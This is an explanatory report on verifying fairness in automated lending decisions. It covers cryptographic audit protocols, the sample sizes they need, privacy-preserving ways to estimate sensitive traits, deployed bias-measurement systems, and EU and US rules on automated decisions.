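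Only two of the design's nine controls work: the gap and a check on whether the model's predicted risks match what happened. The proof tool couldn't handle boosted trees, the kind XGBoost makes. In the experiment, a fixed, published string determined the sample, so a bank could have worked out beforehand which applications the audit would use. The design includes an unpredictable source of randomness, but nobody has implemented it.

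Luck and colleagues showed that a provider that sees the audit data before it finalizes its model can pass the audit even though the model lacks the property being certified. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the audit dataset, and the auditor cares about people who aren't in it. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) had already distinguished test data that only the tester knows from test data that the model's maker also knows.

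The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose depends on the order of events:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw the test cases, at random and independently of the lender, from the population that the model will serve.
3. The lender runs the committed model on these cases and proves that the result is within the limit.

Since the lender can no longer change the model when it sees the cases, it can't fit the model to them. The cases can be used for only one audit. If the lender retrains the model afterwards, it has to make a new commitment, and the auditor has to draw new cases.

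The number of cases determines how much a pass is worth. When the audit measures a model's error rate, the chance that the rate in the test is off by more than a margin δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this is 2e⁻⁸, or less than one in a thousand. A margin of 0.01 needs 40,000 cases for the same assurance.

The auditor has to allow for the margin twice. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 5 per cent and the margin is 2 points. A model that meets the limit might score up to 7 per cent in the test through bad luck, so the auditor passes any model that scores 7 or less. But a model that scores 7 could have a true error rate of up to 9. The auditor can therefore certify only that the rate is below 9 per cent, and an auditor who needs to certify a rate below 5 per cent should set the limit at 1.

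Estimating the approval-rate gap takes more cases than estimating the error rate, because each group's rate uses only part of the sample and both rates can be off. By the same kind of calculation, a margin of 2 points takes 40,000 cases if the groups are equally large, and a margin of 1 point takes 160,000. If only one case in ten comes from the smaller group, a 2-point margin takes about 111,000 cases, which is more than our lender decides in a year. It therefore makes sense for the auditor to draw the same number of cases from each group.

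If the fresh cases are real people, the auditor has to collect their details and give them to the lender, which needs them to run the model. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having both sides generate the test data together, using commitments and a coin toss. The toss can combine a random number from each side, as ExpProof does when it generates neighbours, and both sides can use the result as a seed to generate the same invented applicants.

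The audit takes place before the model goes into use and involves no customers. In one example, the test set had 10,000 invented people with 10 features each, and the model had 100 trees of depth 3. The proof has to cover about 300 comparisons for each person, or 3 million in all. The proof took 42 seconds to make and 2 seconds to check. If the time grows in proportion to the number of cases, a test with 40,000 people would take under three minutes.

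The weak point of any such test is the recipe for generating the invented people. If it leaves out that many women in the lender's region work part-time, the audit won't reveal that the model penalises part-time work. Deciding who writes the recipe is also difficult, because the lender knows its applicants better than the auditor does.

### Proving a limit without test cases

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that needs no records of individuals, real or invented. It uses the model's secret weights and two kinds of public statistics, both of which a census office could publish. The first is how far apart the groups' averages are for each input, such as income, and the second is how far individuals vary from their group's average. The proof shows that the gap in outcomes between groups can't exceed a certain size for any set of applicants who fit the statistics.

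Logistic regression is the simplest case. Suppose men's average income is 2,000 euros higher than women's, and the model adds 0.0001 to its sum for each euro. Income then makes the groups' average sums differ by 0.2. The function that turns the sum into a probability never rises by more than 0.25 per unit, so this difference can add at most 0.05 to the gap. Because the function is curved, the bound also includes an allowance for variation between individuals. In a neural network, each layer can enlarge a difference by at most a factor called its spectral norm, and the bound uses the norm of every layer.

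Proving this takes far less work than proving what the model does with thousands of people. The system handled a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, so the method is practical even for a lender with a much larger model than ours.

The bound covers only the average of the model's outputs, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. A lender turns those into decisions with a cut-off. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, but with a cut-off at 0.5, the lender approves all of the men and none of the women. A lender that publishes this kind of bound should therefore say how it sets its cut-off, and an auditor should still count the decisions. Census figures may also poorly describe the people who apply to this lender.

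### Auditing the decisions the lender really made

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proposes an audit of live decisions. In the first phase, the lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is within the limit on a dataset. Because the lender chooses the dataset, this proves little by itself, but the later phases would expose a poor choice.

The method for reducing the gap at this stage gives each group its own cut-off. This is legally risky for our lender, because setting a different cut-off for women means treating applicants differently by sex, which discrimination law often forbids. The rest of the design works just as well with one cut-off for everybody.

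In the second phase, people apply for loans:

1. The applicant sends a signed application, and the two sides agree on a random value.
2. The lender replies with a signed decision.
3. The applicant hashes the application, the random value and the decision together, and sends the hash to the auditor.

The exchange takes 0.22 to 0.25 seconds because no zero-knowledge proof is generated while the applicant waits. The two signatures settle disputes. For example, if a refused applicant sends the auditor a false hash to make the lender look guilty, the lender can show what the applicant signed.

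In the third phase, the lender proves to the auditor that the gap across all recorded decisions is within the limit. A random procedure then picks the same number of decisions from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model produced the recorded decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

Checking a sample is enough because faking the gap takes many false records. To make the gap look smaller by an amount ε, the lender has to shift at least one group's approval rate by ε/2, so roughly that share of the group's records must be false. The chance of catching the lender with ν checks in each group is at least

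1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The number of checks doesn't depend on how many decisions the lender made, so an audit of 10 million decisions needs no more checks than an audit of 100,000. The experiments used 7,600 checks, 3,800 for each group.

| How much smaller the lender makes the gap look | Checks per group for a 99% chance of discovery | Chance of escaping 3,800 checks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 459 | Practically none |
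| 1 point | 919 | 1 in 187 million |
| 0.5 points | 1,840 | 1 in 13,500 |
| 0.25 points | 3,682 | 1 in 116 |

An auditor should calculate the sample size from the formula, because Franzese and colleagues at one point give 1 in 187 million for only 1,000 checks per group, where the formula gives about 1 in 150.

With a logistic regression, the audit took about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) on a laptop, most of it spent checking the applicants' hashes inside the proof. A large neural network would take much longer. For one with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate an average of 9.7 seconds for each decision the lender made. That average seems to be taken over about a million decisions, in which case the whole audit would take about 112 days.

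The auditor learns how many applicants belonged to each group and an upper limit on the size of the model. The guarantees depend on the lender, the applicants and the auditor not colluding, and on the applicants being real people who describe themselves truthfully. If the lender in the first example could invent 100 women and approve them all, the women's approval rate would rise from 55 to 59 per cent.

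The design also needs applicants to send in their hashes. Few people will do that by hand, and if the lender's own app does it for them, the lender is again producing the evidence. An app from a consumer group or the regulator would be safer. Alternatively, the auditor could use the lists of hashes that the lender already puts in its log, and rely on some applicants to check that their own list is there.

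*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, presents live auditing as the answer to two ways a certificate based on a fixed dataset can fail. The provider may cheat, or the pool of applicants may change, which can happen even to an honest lender. If a factory closes and a thousand of its mostly male workers apply for loans, a model that passed in January may have a wide gap between men and women by June.

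### Proofs of individual fairness

Individual fairness is harder to prove because it concerns people similar to the applicant, including people who never applied. *FairProof* (2024) proves it for small neural networks built from units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a network divides all possible applicants into regions with flat borders. Within each region, the same units output zero, so the model is a weighted sum of the applicant's features.

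FairProof uses this geometry to prove how much an applicant's other details could change, for either sex, without changing the decision. If income is the only other input and the certified distance is 3,000 euros, any man or woman whose income is within 3,000 euros of the applicant's would have had the same decision. This shows the applicant how close the decision was, which they couldn't learn from an approval-rate gap.

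The difficulty is the number of regions, since ten units can be on or off in 1,024 combinations and 32 units in over 4 billion. According to Franzese and colleagues, FairProof needed about four minutes per applicant for a network with ten such units and 130 parameters. At that rate, 100,000 applicants would take roughly nine months of computing.

*Certified but Private* (2026) describes a newer system, PANDA, which proves that small changes to an input can't change a deeper network's answer, a property called robustness. A lender could presumably use such a proof for fairness by counting a change of sex among the small changes. *Certified but Private* also argues for checking people one by one, on the ground that methods based on aggregate statistics, such as FairZK and OATH, give weaker guarantees.

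Rathi and colleagues, a student team at MIT, add two checks of individual fairness to the OATH audit. The first compares every pair of real applicants and requires the same decision for any two whose details, apart from sex, differ by less than a set amount. With 100,000 applicants, there are about 5 billion pairs. The auditor gets one pass-or-fail result, and a single pair that breaks the rule is enough to fail.

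A lender with a cut-off would almost certainly fail this check. If the rule requires an income of 30,000 euros, an applicant earning 29,990 is refused and one earning 30,010 gets a loan, though neither has suffered discrimination. The check would be more useful if it counted the pairs with different outcomes and compared how often the man got the loan with how often the woman did.

The second check runs the model twice for each applicant, once with the sex reversed, and requires the same answer both times. This takes only one extra run per person. Like a similar proposal by Kroll and colleagues, it does not detect a model that uses something closely related to sex.

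### One certificate or repeated checks

The designs that measure the gap either certify a model once, before anyone applies, as AudiFair does, or check real decisions at intervals, as OATH does. The computing times in the table come from different machines and models, so they indicate only rough scale.

| | One certificate before launch | Repeated audits of live decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data the check uses | Invented people, or a fresh sample of real ones | Every applicant |
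| What the auditor learns | Whether the model passed | Whether the decisions passed, and the size of each group |
| Computing | 42 seconds for 10,000 cases and 100 small trees | A quarter of a second per application, plus 83 minutes per audit |
| What a pass means | The committed model will probably stay within the limit for people like the test cases | The decisions the lender has already made were within the limit |
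| Main weakness | The applicants, or the model in use, may change | It finds a problem only after people have been refused |

The certificate clearly protects privacy better than repeated audits do, because it can work without real people's data. Repeated audits require the lender to keep each applicant's group label for as long as the audit may need it. The auditor doesn't see the labels, but a thief who breaks into the lender's systems might.

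The certificate does not close the deployment integrity gap unless the lender also attaches a proof to each decision or faces a later audit. Our lender's model is small enough that it can prove every decision. It would then need no sampling, and could prove the approval-rate gap by counting the decisions already proved. The sampling in OATH is more useful to a lender whose model is too large for this.

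Doing both is practical for our lender. A certificate based on invented applicants could stop a bad model before it harms anyone, and a count of real decisions every three months would show whether the invented applicants were realistic. With 12,500 people in each group per quarter, the count's margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. A small lender with 2,000 applicants a year would still have a margin of 4.3 points after a full year, so the certificate may be its only test that can detect a modest gap.

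Repeated checks also raise the risk of false alarms. Uddin and colleagues treat the auditor's decision as a statistical test, which can flag a lender that is within the limit or miss one that isn't. If an auditor tests every month and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, a lender whose underlying gap is exactly at the limit has a 46 per cent chance of at least one alarm within a year. The auditor can require stronger evidence at each test, or examine more decisions after a single alarm before accusing the lender.

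## Measuring discrimination without a file of sensitive traits

The fairness proofs all assumed that the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to. Our lender never asked about ethnicity, sex or disability, so it doesn't have this information. Asking doesn't always solve the problem. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's US members have answered its voluntary survey about race. Those members differ measurably from the rest. LinkedIn's statistical correction for this difference could recover the direction of a bias but not its size.

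If every applicant did say whether they were disabled, the lender would hold a list of its disabled applicants that a thief could copy. The auditor needs only a few totals and can get them without such a list by estimating the trait, keeping traits and decisions with separate holders, or blurring the totals before publishing them. LinkedIn combines versions of all three methods.

### What the law allows

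The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex isn't on the list, which is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, so the lender can record sex under the ordinary rules. Disability will usually count as health data.

The original AI Act told providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, as van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes, and only they could use special categories to do so. In July 2026 the European Union replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the makers of other AI systems. Anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

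- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
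- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

In January, the EU's data protection bodies asked for the exception to remain narrowly defined and limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test. A lender that built its own model will have a duty to look for bias once the high-risk rules start, while one that bought its model is permitted but not required to do so.

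Under the fourth condition, a lender relying on Article 4a can't give an outside auditor a file of applicants' ethnicities. It could still use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a total is correct without revealing the individual records. The deletion rule also makes it hard to keep group labels for quarterly audits. Estimating ethnicity probably doesn't avoid these conditions, because the GDPR protects data that reveal ethnic origin, and an estimate for a named person is meant to reveal it.

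On 22 April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the "effects test" from its regulation on equal credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a group. The change took effect on 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using the test and was looking for direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The regulation has long barred most lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, except for mortgages.

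A gap in approval rates is evidence of discriminatory effects, so it is now of little use to a federal credit regulator outside housing. The effects test survives in housing because the Fair Housing Act still supports it, according to LexBlog's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026).

### Estimating ethnicity from name and address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census tables to work out the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

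Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) ÷ (the same product added up over all groups)

Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. The applicant's area is home to 0.03 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.01 per cent of its white population. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.00012 for Black and 0.00006 for white, so the applicant is Black with probability two-thirds.

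The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a group, which is often untrue. LinkedIn also uses tables from the 2010 census. Osoba and colleagues checked the method against the survey answers and found that adding first names made no meaningful difference, while dropping the area made estimates worse for smaller groups. They scored whole sets of probabilities, so their results can't be converted into a percentage of people misclassified, and the check covers only people who chose to answer the survey.

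The effect of a given error rate on the measured gap is easier to calculate. Suppose an audit covers 2,000 applicants. Based on name and address, half have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to a minority and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. If these probabilities are accurate and the auditor assigns everyone to the more likely group, a fifth of the labels will be wrong. The lender approved 520 applicants from the first half and 580 from the second.

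LinkedIn avoids labelling people by counting each person fractionally, according to the probability that they belong to each group. If 520 of 1,000 people with an 80 per cent chance of being in the minority were approved, and 580 of 1,000 people with a 20 per cent chance, the minority's approval rate would be (0.8 × 520 + 0.2 × 580) ÷ 1,000, or 53.2 per cent. The majority's would be 56.8 per cent.

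| | If the lender approves 50% of the minority and 60% of the majority, wherever they live | If approval depends only on name and address |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10 points | 3.6 points |
| Gap with fractional counting | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Gap with everyone in the likelier group | 6 points | 6 points |

Both explanations produce the same 520 and 580 approvals, so the auditor can't tell from these data which is true. Fractional counting shrinks the gap to about a third of its true size in one case and measures it correctly in the other. Assigning everyone to a group makes the gap too small in one case and too large in the other. Fractional counting can also overstate the gap if the lender approves minority applicants more often than majority applicants with similar names and addresses.

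Osoba and colleagues warn of the shrinkage, which gets worse as names and addresses become less informative. The shrinkage would probably affect our lender too. The lender's model uses postcode and income, and if minority applicants tend to earn less than their neighbours, the true gap is larger than the fractional estimate. An auditor could check by asking a random sample of applicants directly, although those who reply may again be unrepresentative.

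A European lender would have trouble using this method because the relevant divisions in Europe vary by country and include migration status, religion and Roma descent. The US government, by contrast, has a standard list of racial categories, though even that list is changing, since federal agencies must adopt a Middle Eastern or North African category by March 2029. Surnames and postcodes also cannot be used to infer disability.

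### Keeping traits and decisions with separate holders

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. Suppose a disability charity has asked loan applicants, with their explicit consent, whether they are disabled. The charity has a list of their answers, and the lender has a list of its decisions. Both use the lender's random receipt numbers to put their lists in the same order. An auditor wants to know how many disabled applicants got a loan.

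Here is the calculation for four applicants, keeping only the last digit of every result. A helper, such as a university, supplies the random digits.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's data (1 = disabled) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lender's data (1 = approved) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random digits for the charity | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Random digits for the lender | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Charity sends to lender | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
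| Lender sends to charity | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

1. The helper multiplies the two rows of random digits column by column and adds the products: 28 + 16 + 5 + 54 = 103, which ends in 3. It splits the 3 into two random parts, 8 for the charity and 5 for the lender, since 8 + 5 = 13.
2. Each side adds its random digits to its data and sends the result to the other.
3. The lender multiplies the charity's message by its own decisions and adds its part: 8 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 5 = 15, which ends in 5.
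4. The charity multiplies the lender's message by its own random digits and subtracts its part: 35 + 18 + 5 + 63 − 8 = 113, which ends in 3.
5. The auditor subtracts the charity's result from the lender's: 5 − 3 = 2.

Two disabled applicants, A and D, got loans. The lender learns nothing from the charity's 8 for applicant A, because it could be 1 + 7 or 0 + 8. The helper sees no data, but if it colluded with the lender, they could subtract the random digits and read the traits. With 100,000 applicants, the parties would use remainders from division by a number larger than 100,000.

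The total is exact, so any error comes from the inputs. The charity has data only on the people who answered, and the lender could enter false decisions unless it also proves that they match its commitments.

LinkedIn's version needs no helper. One team holds the ethnicity probabilities, and a product team holds the results of the AI system under test. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, using a method in which the order of encryption doesn't matter, so they can match records without reading each other's IDs. The product team also encrypts its results with a method that lets the first team add the encrypted values together and multiply them by known numbers. The first team computes the weighted totals without being able to read the results, and the product team decrypts only the totals.

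In a test on synthetic data from 40,000 queries, the output matched the known answers to within 0.0003. Testing the software took at least ten times the resources needed to test a comparable program run by one party. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the arrangement protects members from curious staff more than it protects an outside auditor from LinkedIn.

### Adding noise to published totals

An exact total can reveal information about one person. If the charity knows that only one disabled person applied last month, the number of disabled applicants approved shows whether that person was approved. Two totals can do the same if they cover the same people except for one.

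Differential privacy adds random noise to published results to limit what anyone can learn from them about one person. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. For a count of approvals, the auditor can add noise x drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One person's decision changes the count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

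With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A neighbour who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an applicant was approved can be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the count, even knowing every other applicant's decision.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 approvals. The table compares this with sampling error for a group with a 55 per cent approval rate, assuming the group's size is public.

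| Group size | Privacy noise (standard deviation) | Sampling error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 5 points |
| 20 | 7 points | 11 points |

The noise has little effect on results for groups of 1,000 or more. A group of 20 is too small to show reliably how the model would treat future applicants, even without noise. But an auditor who only wants to know what the lender did last year could get an exact answer if no noise were added.

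Each additional question about the same people requires more noise to keep the same level of privacy, because the privacy parameters of the answers add up. If the auditor publishes four counts and wants to keep the total ε at 1, each count gets ε = 0.25, and the noise for a group of 20 rises to 28 percentage points.

LinkedIn adds noise earlier, to the survey answers themselves. With ε = 4.5, it keeps each answer with 94.7 per cent probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random. The factor e^ε is about 90, which is weak protection by itself, so Osoba and colleagues rely on encryption and prompt deletion for most of the remaining protection.

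### What the deployed systems found

The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's software showed housing adverts to an audience whose mix of sexes and estimated races differed from that of the people eligible to see them. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta developed the Variance Reduction System to narrow the difference. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the system collects viewers' surnames and postcodes in batches, sends each full batch to a separate tool that applies BISG and adds noise, and then clears the batch. Meta later extended the system to job adverts voluntarily. According to Public Citizen, court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires anyone outside Meta to review the results.

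LinkedIn first published its design in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) and has since put it into production. Osoba and colleagues found no sign that a system that ranks members treated Black, Hispanic and Native American members unfairly compared with others in its top six places. They also found that the quality of another system's recommendations to members didn't differ significantly between six ethnic groups.

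These results are weaker than they sound because the estimates shrink real gaps and the confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty about who belongs to which group. LinkedIn also finds a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a lenient test. In the earlier example, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 men and 550 of 1,000 women, and the gap was larger than its margin of error. The lender would still pass LinkedIn's test, because the men's interval (57.0 to 63.0 per cent) overlaps the women's (51.9 to 58.1 per cent). LinkedIn leaves out residents of some states because of those states' privacy laws.

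Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, measures how often guests succeed in booking. It uses perceived race, which the company judged from first names and profile photos, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Perceived race suits this purpose because a host who discriminates also acts on what they perceive. The first results came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests.

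| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived to be white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Success rate, guests perceived to be Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The gap in booking failure rates between guests perceived to be Black and guests perceived to be white nearly halved from 2021 to 2023, but much of that is because failures became rarer for everyone. The first group failed to book 1.46 times as often as the second in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* attributes the improvement to several causes, including wider access to bookings that don't need a host's approval.

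In the Boston wage-gap study, which has run since 2015, each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the masked totals to Boston University and the random numbers to a third party. The third party sends the university only the sum of the random numbers, so the university can work out the overall total but not any single employer's, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains.

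The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11 per cent of the area's workforce. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender wage gap fell from 21 cents per dollar in 2023 to 12 cents, while the racial gap grew from 27 to 31 cents. The gender gap narrowed partly because men's pay fell, which the researchers couldn't explain from their data. Employers take part voluntarily, so changes in which employers participate can also affect the figures.

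A Massachusetts law now requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit wage data, and the state chose the university to build the platform for the statewide reports. Compulsory reporting should reduce the bias that arises when employers choose whether to take part, at least among larger employers.

### Why small groups are the hardest

Exact published totals expose members of small groups the most, because they are easy to recognise. Adding enough random noise to protect them can hide the gap between their outcomes and other people's, so small groups also get the least useful audits.

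Label errors also distort results more for small groups. Suppose 100,000 people answer LinkedIn's survey and 1,000 of them belong to one small group. At LinkedIn's replacement rate, about 947 of the 1,000 keep their true label, while about 1,042 people from other groups are randomly given that label. More than half of the people with the label would then belong to other groups. An analyst who knows the replacement rate can subtract the expected number of false labels, but the resulting estimate is less certain.

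When groups are small, auditors usually merge them, as LinkedIn did when it combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members to get a more sensitive test. Merging can hide the worst disparities. If a lender approves 60 per cent of the majority, 588 of 980 people from one minority and 4 of 20 from another, the merged minority group has an approval rate of 59.2 per cent. That is 0.8 points below the majority's rate, although the smaller minority's rate is 40 points below it.

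Pooling across lenders is better when many of them serve the same small group. If 50 lenders each have 20 applicants from the group, the lenders can use multiparty computation to add up their approvals and add noise once to the total, which gives an error of 0.14 percentage points in the approval rate for all 1,000 applicants. If each lender published its own noisy count instead, the error would be about 1 percentage point. But pooling only lets the auditor learn whether the lenders as a whole treat the group badly, not which ones do.

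To examine one lender, the auditor can test its model on invented applicants from the small group, as AudiFair does. But inventing them takes data about the group, and the auditor has the least data about small groups.

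## What regulators could verify

Our lender cannot withhold its file from a data protection authority. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles every such authority to all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, such as details of the scoring model. Its staff have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

From December 2027 the AI Act will give a second authority access. Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, and for a bank's credit model this will normally be the financial supervisor. On a reasoned request, providers must hand over the logs they control. They must also give the authority access to their documentation and their training and testing data. The authority may demand source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and couldn't settle the matter with tests based on the data and documents. That clause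 doesn't mention a model's weights, so a lender could dispute whether the authority can demand them.

The supervisor will often be the first outsider to examine the system, because the Act lets providers certify their own compliance for credit and most other uses in Annex III.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers, but over fewer systems. Since July it alone supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it can carry out inspections and impose recurring penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover while an infringement continues.

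The lender has little legal ground for hiding records from its regulator. But regulators lose data too, which is a practical reason to limit what they take away. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau disclosed that an employee had sent records of about 256,000 consumers to a personal email account.

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are most useful for audits by people who have no legal power to demand records, such as hired auditors, university researchers and the public. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to authorities outside the EU, even when a foreign court orders them, so a European lender with customers in California might be able to send an investigator there a proof about its records when it is not allowed to send the records themselves.

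### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019, but told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's decision, refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

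The information the agency gave CK seemed wrong, because the score it disclosed showed very good credit although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. An administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what she would need: her own data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To check all that, she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would contain other people's data.

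The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because a layperson can't follow them. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Our lender could do this by rerunning its committed model with a higher income.

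If a company believes that explaining a decision would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret, because the weighing has to happen case by case. The law firm A&O Shearman expects questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and more work for the authorities (*CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, Mondaq).

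Commitments would make some of that work easier. If Dun & Bradstreet had lodged a commitment to each score on the day of calculation, the authority could have had the commitment to CK's score opened and compared the score with what the agency told her. The authority could also have chosen the comparison cases itself, instead of relying on a list from the agency as the expert's plan did.

### New York City, Colorado and California

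American law on automated decisions is piecemeal, and the parts relevant to audits mostly concern notices. New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that employers use to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notices.

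An independent auditor must conduct the audit and calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so our lender's approval rates of 55 and 60 per cent would give a ratio of 0.92. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only this kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so if an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that its tool isn't covered.

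Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The governor signed it in May to replace a broader act from 2024. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, our lender would have 30 days after a refusal to describe the tool's role in it. The lender would also have to let the applicant correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the case. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant.

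Under the bill, the lender must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs. The bill's examples of such records are version identifiers, changelogs and documents about changes made to reduce risks. The bill doesn't expressly require the lender to keep each applicant's inputs and score, and nobody can rerun a decision without them.

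Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says the state plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding.

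California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* describes consumers' rights to get information about such decisions and to opt out of them. The same package requires certain businesses to carry out risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, count the package among the agency's most significant rules so far.

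*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's and California's laws. Colorado's covers a tool even if it only guides or assists a decision, as long as its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. California's applies only if no one involved understands the output, analyses it with the other evidence and has the authority to change the decision. A lender whose staff sign every decision could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's. Whether California's applies would depend partly on whether those staff analysed the output, which is the kind of fact that Janssen found a flawless log can't establish.

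### What inspections have found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary, DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

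The reviewers missed the problems even though the bias audits were on public websites, so privacy played no part in this failure and cryptography would not have helped. A checklist and a colleague who knew some statistics probably would have.

Complaints didn't fill the gap. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached DCWP. The same fault would badly weaken a log that relies on applicants to report missing decisions. If 1 per cent of applicants would complain, losing three-quarters of the complaints would cut the chance that the regulator hears about at least one of 100 hidden refusals from 63 to 22 per cent.

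Few employers published anything. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Most of the audits showed ratios above the federal employment regulator's rule-of-thumb threshold, and the researchers suspected that employers with bad results had withheld them because publishing could invite a lawsuit. Gerchick et al. (2025) later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024 and had 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

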